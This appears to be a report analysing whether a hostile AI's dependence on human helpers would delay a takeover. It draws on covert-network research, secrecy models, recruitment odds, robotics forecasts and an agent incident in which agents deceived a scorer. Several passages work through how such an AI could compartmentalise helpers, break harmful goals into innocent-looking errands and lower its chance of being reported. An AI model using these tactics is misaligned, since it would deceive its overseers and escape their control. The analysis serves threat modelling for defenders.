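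Later researchers also took from Erickson the idea that secret groups grow through existing friendships and family ties, because members want recruits they can trust. This limits how fast a group can expand, since each member trusts only so many people. An AI that advertises for helpers avoids this limit but gives up the loyalty that comes with existing ties. Erickson used a handful of very different cases to explain how secret groups were structured, and did not measure how quickly they were discovered. More than thirty years later, Oliver found that researchers had hardly tested the main theories of how covert groups recruit.

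Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit dealt with speed more directly in a 2007 paper on efficiency and security. They compared the network behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 with a drug-importing network in Montreal. Their main idea was "time-to-task", the time a group has before it must act. Drug importers need regular shipments to make money, so they have to communicate often, while terrorists preparing a single attack can wait. *Analyzing covert social network foundation behind terrorism disaster* (2007) summarises the finding: a longer time-to-task is linked to a more security-oriented structure. Only the traffickers had a core of busy, well-connected people.

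The data on the hijackers came from Valdis Krebs, who pieced together their contacts from news reports. In the network of their oldest and most trusted ties, a message between two of the 19 men would have had to pass along 4.75 links on average. A few meetings added temporary contacts and reduced this to 2.79. The hijackers could thus coordinate when they needed to, and they spent the rest of the time largely apart. Conspirators who did not board the planes also passed information between the hijackers.

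Morselli and colleagues compared only one network of each kind, so they could not show that the time available caused the difference. The two groups also differed in their aims, their size and how outsiders learned about them. Journalists reconstructed one network after the attack. Police had listened to the other's phone calls, and a wiretap is bound to make the people who talk most on the phone look important.

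Some evidence suggests that members of a group have more contact with each other as they prepare to act. Scott Helfstein and Dominick Wright studied the networks behind six terrorist attacks, five in South East Asia and one in Madrid. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) reports that all six networks became denser and more cohesive as the attack approached, with little sign that members rearranged their contacts to protect secrecy. Perhaps the members felt safe, or thought the work was more urgent than caution. Or investigators may have learned more about the last few weeks than about the years before.

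Beyond these studies, the findings conflict. Oliver lists some studies that link greater risk to denser networks and others that link it to sparser ones, and the results for centralisation are just as mixed. Part of the confusion comes from comparing groups of different sizes. If one person is in contact with everyone and the others are in contact only with that person, the density is 2/*n*. That is 40% for a group of five and 4% for a group of 50, so the smaller group would look dense and the larger one sparse even though their structure is the same.

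### What compartmentalisation costs

A principal that keeps its helpers apart limits what any of them can reveal. If 20 helpers all know one another, the police could learn the other 19 names from the first one they question. The police would learn none of those names if each helper knew only the principal, but then the helpers couldn't coordinate without it.

Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, turned this dilemma into a formal model. They give each possible network of *n* people a score for efficiency and a score for secrecy, then multiply the two. Efficiency is

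*I* = *n*(*n* − 1)/(sum of the distances between all pairs, counted in both directions),

where the distance is the number of links a message has to cross. It equals 1 when everybody is in direct contact and falls as messages need more go-betweens.

Secrecy, *S*, is the expected share of a group of *n* members that stays hidden after one member is discovered. In the simplest version, every member is equally likely to be discovered, and each of that person's contacts is exposed with probability *c*. If the discovered member has *d* contacts, the expected share still hidden is (*n* − 1 − *cd*)/*n*, and *S* is the average of this over all members.

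In a group of five where everyone is in contact with everyone, *I* is 1 and *S* is 0.8 × (1 − *c*). If all contact runs through one person, *I* drops to 0.625, because most messages cross two links, and *S* is 0.8 − 0.32*c*. If investigators have no chance of tracing contacts (*c* = 0), the fully connected group has the higher total score, 0.80 against 0.50. If they are certain to find every contact (*c* = 1), the fully connected group scores zero and the group with a central person scores 0.30. The two scores are equal at *c* = 0.5, and this is also true for larger groups.

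Lindelauf and colleagues also tried a version in which well-connected members are more likely to be discovered first. A single central person is then a liability, and rings and wheels score best because they spread contacts more evenly.

These results are mathematical and use no data on how real groups fare. Multiplying the two scores is only one way to weigh them, and a group in a hurry might care much more about efficiency. The model leaves out time, mistakes and members who decide to go to the police. Real groups do not necessarily find the structures it favours, and the six attack networks apparently did not try to. Their members could not see the whole network, which Oliver points out is true of covert groups in general, but an AI that had recruited every helper itself could see all of it.

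The price-fixing conspiracies in the American heavy electrical equipment industry show that keeping conspirators apart is harder for some kinds of work than for others. Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner (1993) used sworn testimony to reconstruct who dealt with whom in three of these conspiracies, which fixed the prices of switchgear, transformers and turbines in the 1950s. Switchgear was fairly standard equipment, and the companies could share out many of the orders by a rota known as the "phases of the moon", which set whose turn it was to bid low. Senior executives could therefore leave the routine to their subordinates. Large turbines were built to order, and each bid raised questions that could not be settled by rota, so the executives had to meet.

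According to OpenScienceASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”*, the turbine conspiracy was the most centralised of the three conspiracy networks. Theories of legitimate business predict the reverse, that complicated work goes best with decentralised decisions. Participants at the centre of a network were more likely to be found guilty, and so were top executives in the turbine conspiracy. None of the three networks was sparse, with densities between 23% and 36%.

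All three conspiracies ended in court, so we can't tell from the study which structure would have stayed hidden longest. The verdicts show who was punished after the conspiracies were exposed, but not necessarily why they were exposed. Still, the contrast between switchgear and turbines probably applies to an AI's helpers too. Keeping people apart hinders their work only a little if it follows a fixed routine, but a lot if each job raises new questions.

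An AI in the central position would avoid one of these drawbacks because it could pass messages on at once. Suppose two helpers each take four hours on average to see a message. If one asks the other a question directly, the answer arrives after about eight hours. If the question and answer both go through an equally slow human go-between, it takes about 16. With an AI as the go-between, it takes about eight.

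The AI can pass on only what somebody thinks to ask, however. Suppose one helper builds a crate and another hires a van. Had they talked, one of them would probably have mentioned the width of the van's doors. If neither knows about the other, and the AI has not thought of the doors either, nobody finds out whether the crate fits until the morning of the move. This is a smaller version of the problem Feynman found at Oak Ridge, and faster messages do not solve it. Fixing it may also undo the secrecy, because the quickest way is to let the two helpers talk to each other.

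Keeping helpers apart can also weaken cooperation. In *How to Organize Crime*, Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006) present an economic model of criminal organisations. They assume that sharing information makes it easier for members to cooperate but leaves the organisation more vulnerable to the police. The best structure can be either a hierarchy or a set of separate cells, depending on how the police try to detect the organisation. A helper who knows nobody else involved may also find it easier to quit, because they have no colleagues to let down.

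Groups that give their parts more freedom also risk losing control of them. As pressure on al-Qaeda grew after 2001, it moved from a company-like chain of command towards affiliates that acted on their own. This made it harder to destroy, but its leaders lost control of some affiliates, and one became Islamic State, a rival organisation. An AI whose helpers can't consult each other has the same choice on a small scale. It can make every decision itself and risk missing what only the people on the spot can see, or let them use their own judgement and accept that they may not do what it wanted.

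## Whether this delay would hold back a hostile AI

In the 56-day plan, refusals and mistakes added 16 days, and reports left only a 57% chance of finishing unnoticed. A hostile AI would face such losses only if it had to rely on people who might object, and the losses would matter only if somebody used the time. The argument that human friction would hold it back therefore rests on four claims:

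1. The plan includes steps that only people can do.
2. Enough of those people will question, refuse, report, quit or make mistakes.
3. The AI cannot remove this friction without losing speed or becoming easier to notice.
4. The lost time or the exposure lets others stop the plan.

The argument holds only if all four claims are true. If each has an independent 70% chance of being true, the whole argument has a 24% chance (0.7^4). Even if the argument is wrong, the AI might fail for other reasons, such as its developer catching it before it contacts anyone.

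### Robots as substitutes

If robots could do the physical work, human helpers could no longer delay the AI, but forecasters disagree by decades about when robots will be able to. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could become self-sufficient, meaning that it could keep running and growing its own population even if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

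Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world spread slowly even after they work. Six years before the debate, he wrote about small delivery robots at a Virginia university that seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee adds that robot hands are far worse than human ones, and that a robot that needs weekly repairs can't replace a worker who lasts 30 years. He expects factories to buy cheap specialised machines and keep a person nearby to carry the parts.

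Cotra thinks robots mainly lack good enough minds, which AI companies are improving quickly. She believes manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, it would pass 10 million a year after a decade, with about 20 million built in total. Lee's point about repairs matters because 20 million robots that soon break down would be worth much less than the same number of human workers.

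Others expect a faster build-up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario forecast *AI 2027*, told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that once very capable AI exists in data centres, its lack of bodies and infrastructure will be the main limit on its influence. He imagines AI converting car factories to make robots, as governments converted factories in wartime, and creating a robot economy within months. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* notes that the faster this happens, the sooner an AI could overthrow humanity, other things being equal.

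Most plans would require much less than self-sufficiency, however. If robots took over 15 of the 20 steps in the 56-day plan and reported nothing, the chance of finishing unreported would rise from 57% to 87%, even though people would still do the other five steps. Partial automation could therefore remove most of the risk of being reported long before Lee's 50 years are up.

For now, even businesses built to run without human managers need people for physical work. Lukas Petersson told Fortune that Andon Labs' operations have zero human "decision-makers", but people still make the coffee. More copies of the AI would not change that, and the copies may not all act together. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that only about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unsanctioned attack on another company.

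### People who already do the work

An AI might also need neither robots nor hired strangers, because people would do what it needed for their own reasons. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes how AI agents could set up a hidden "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company without permission. The agents would weaken the company's monitoring and draw in newer, more capable models, while the company handed over more and more of its work to them. Eventually governments and armies might depend on the same systems, which could then seize power.

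In this scenario, electricians wire the data centres because their employer pays them to, and an official buys the software because it works. Nobody gets a strange request from an unknown client, so these people have nothing to refuse or report, and the research on refusal and reporting does not apply to them. The people who could notice something wrong are mostly the AI company's own staff.

In August 2026 Cotra expected that leading AI agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. The later steps depend on how fast other people adopt AI, and a hidden group of agents cannot easily speed up an army's purchasing. Even this ordinary waiting gives defenders a chance to find the agents.

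The AI would still need people after it took power. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* points out that an AI that harms the people who maintain it undermines its own survival. This gives it a good reason not to kill everyone, but only a weak reason not to take control and keep people working.

Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's instructions. Lee thinks this would be technically possible at least a decade before robots could replace people. Cotra asks whether a few thousand people might be enough, with machines doing the rest. Lee guesses it would take tens of millions, because the work is scattered. For example, if the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine.

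How far this delay would hold back a hostile AI depends heavily on how many people it needs. Cotra notes that once an AI needs only hundreds or thousands, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" could be enough. An AI that needs tens of millions has to get whole countries to cooperate. Lee hopes people would not tolerate this.

History only partly supports the hope that this delay would hold back a hostile AI. Dutch railway workers ran trains for the German occupiers for four years, including trains that deported Jews, before about 30,000 of them went on strike in September 1944. The Germans then kept their military trains moving with their own crews. An AI could respond the same way only if it had robots or other people in reserve. Once an AI rules openly, helpers also have nobody to report it to, so they can resist only by refusing, quitting or deliberately doing bad work.

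### Helpers with nothing to object to

Even if the AI has to hire people, most of them might have no reason to resist, because nothing is wrong with their own tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence campaigns that used people in this way. Humans ran both campaigns and used ChatGPT as one of their tools, so the campaigns are evidence about the helpers but not about AIs that direct people.

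In one case, Russian operators controlled the Social Research Center, which they presented as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators recruited local people to do the research, apparently without telling them about the Russian connection. OpenAI concluded from the available evidence that these employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation". They seem to have produced much of the centre's published material in good faith.

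The operators of the Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and pitched articles to editors under their names. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. Editors have more reason than most people to check who is writing to them, but OpenAI has not said how many turned the articles down, so the acceptance rate is unknown.

Antoniuk mentions no complaint from the researchers or the editors. This is weak evidence that nobody complained, because OpenAI can see how people use ChatGPT but not what they tell the police in Buenos Aires. OpenAI intervened by banning the operators' accounts. For a hostile AI, the nearest equivalent to that intervention would be its developer noticing what it was doing.

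JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, also warns that an agent could use RentAHuman to divide a harmful goal into errands that each look harmless, so that no worker would see enough to object. The lawyer adds that it is unclear whom a prosecutor could then charge.

The objection is weaker for plans in which a few steps can't pass as ordinary errands, because those steps can carry most of the risk of a report. Suppose 17 of the 20 steps look innocent and have a 0.1% chance of a report per attempt, while the other three are plainly suspicious and have a 5% chance. If each attempt has a 70% chance of success, the total risk of a report is 2.4% for the 17 innocent-looking steps and 19% for the three suspicious ones. The plan then has a 79% chance of finishing unreported.

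Software can do much of the incriminating desk work, as ChatGPT did when the Russian operators used it to create fake leaked documents. Human helpers would then become suspicious mainly when asked to do physical acts that look wrong to them, and some plans, like the one in Yudkowsky's scenario, may not require any such acts.

### Allies who know

Some people might help a hostile AI willingly, whether for money, out of conviction or in the hope of a good position if it succeeded. Searching for them would be risky. If one person in a thousand would agree, the AI would have to approach about 1,000 people on average to find one, and about 50 people would report it if 5% of those who refused did so. The AI would avoid most of that risk if sympathisers came to it first.

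A single ally with authority could help a hostile AI more than many hired workers. Subordinates would get orders from their usual boss and might never learn that an AI was involved. They would also be reluctant to speak up, since few people in Red Goat's survey said they would report a senior colleague.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a related danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson discusses in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). They are mainly concerned with people who use AI to seize power. Such people have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working, and could be stopped if either refused. Leaders who could replace both with AI systems loyal only to them would no longer face that check.

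The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 shows how subordinates can check a plot by refusing orders. The plotters included the heads of the army and the KGB, but an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Coup plotters can succeed without much enthusiasm from other officers. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers tend to side with whoever they expect to win, so plotters try to make success look certain. If Singh is right, an AI that already seemed to be winning could get by with people who merely stood aside. Before that point, its allies would have the same reason as cartel members to go to the authorities before the others did.

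### When odd requests become ordinary

People might also stop finding an AI's requests strange, though surveys suggest that many still dislike the idea of an AI boss. ARY News' *AI Manager Role Accepted by 15 Percent of Americans in New Poll* reports that 15% of 1,397 American adults told Quinnipiac University in March 2026 that they would take a job in which an AI program assigned their tasks and schedule. RadioLocman's *Poll* reports that 80% would not. ARY News treats the 15% as a sign of growing acceptance, but one poll can't show a change.

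People object less when survey questions are milder. In a Workday survey of 3,000 business leaders, described in ASIS International's *You’re Not My Real Boss! Workers Balk at AI Agent Managers*, 75% were comfortable working alongside AI agents and 30% were comfortable taking orders from one. Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise* found that 45% of workers, and 59% of the youngest generation, were comfortable with AI managing or directing aspects of their work.

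These attitudes probably matter less than they seem to, because fifteen per cent of American adults is about 40 million people, far more than any plan in this report would need.

A bigger change may be that an odd request becomes weaker evidence of harm. Suppose one job in 1,000 is harmful, and 90% of harmful jobs look odd. If only 1% of harmless jobs look odd, about one odd job in 12 is harmful, and a worker who notices one has good reason to worry. If clumsy AI clients make 20% of harmless jobs look odd, the figure falls to about one in 220, and most workers would be right to dismiss the oddness.

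The baristas at the café in Stockholm treated Mona's strange purchases as a joke. One of the marketplace jobs JURIST describes is to find a tree that looks thirsty and water it. People would remember such a request from a stranger in the street, but it doesn't stand out on a site full of similar jobs.

As AI improves, odd requests could again become a useful warning of a hostile AI, because ordinary AI clients would make fewer mistakes such as ordering eggs for a café without a stove. Experienced workers would also recognize odd requests more easily, since someone who has done 200 jobs for AI clients knows what a normal one looks like. But a more capable hostile AI would make fewer odd requests too, and nobody knows which improvement would matter more.

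Wider use of AI employers may also bring more formal checks. Payments on RentAHuman go through ordinary cards and bank transfers, according to a commentary in JURIST, so banks have a chance to notice them. The lawyer who wrote it registered from Iran and learned at once that jobs were unavailable there. This crude filter shut out an honest person, but it didn't depend on anyone becoming suspicious. A rule that tied every AI client to a responsible human could help investigators trace a helper's report to the principal, which is often the hardest step.

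### Whether anyone acts in time

Exposure and delay protect people only if someone responds, and the report about Moussaoui is one of several that led to too little action. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Cotra said government agencies might not be able to interpret the evidence about AI fast enough, or build enough shared understanding to sound an alarm.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives a rough idea of how long an inquiry might take. Wijk and colleagues studied what the agents did between 7 and 13 July 2026 and published their findings on 26 August, 44 days after that period ended. If a report on day 13 of the 56-day plan had started an equally long inquiry, its results would have arrived on day 57, the day after the plan ended. However, the three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, so much of the 44 days went on other things. They were also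 not trying to stop an attack in progress.

Even well-informed people can misread an incident at first. Cotra, one of the three, writes that she began with a fundamentally wrong idea of what had happened and badly underestimated how many agents were involved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full inquiry into such an incident could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones that could establish the basic facts sooner.

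People can sometimes stop a plan without understanding it. OpenAI could ban the accounts behind the Russian campaign without knowing exactly who ran them. A developer that learned its model was secretly hiring people could likewise shut the model down first and investigate later, if it still controlled every copy.

Cotra doubts that the next warning will be as clear. The agents in the July attack made little effort to hide from people, and she thinks they easily could have. They were trying to fool an automated scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. A developer that relies on such transcripts could miss the evidence.

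Human helpers can provide evidence from outside the AI's computer systems. If a courier phones the police, for example, the AI can't edit what the courier remembers. Even a few vague reports could be valuable if the developer's records were unreliable. A takeover that stayed inside an AI company, as in Cotra's scenario, would produce no such reports until late.

An AI with no deadline could also wait until robots were better and people were more used to AI employers. Waiting is risky, however, because developers replace their models and improve their monitoring. If the developer had an independent 20% chance each year of discovering or retiring the AI, the AI would have a 51% chance of lasting three years and an 11% chance of lasting ten. At that rate, needing people for another decade would be a serious obstacle even if no helper ever refused or reported anything. Cotra fears that an AI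 could win over the models that replaced it, which would make the obstacle smaller.
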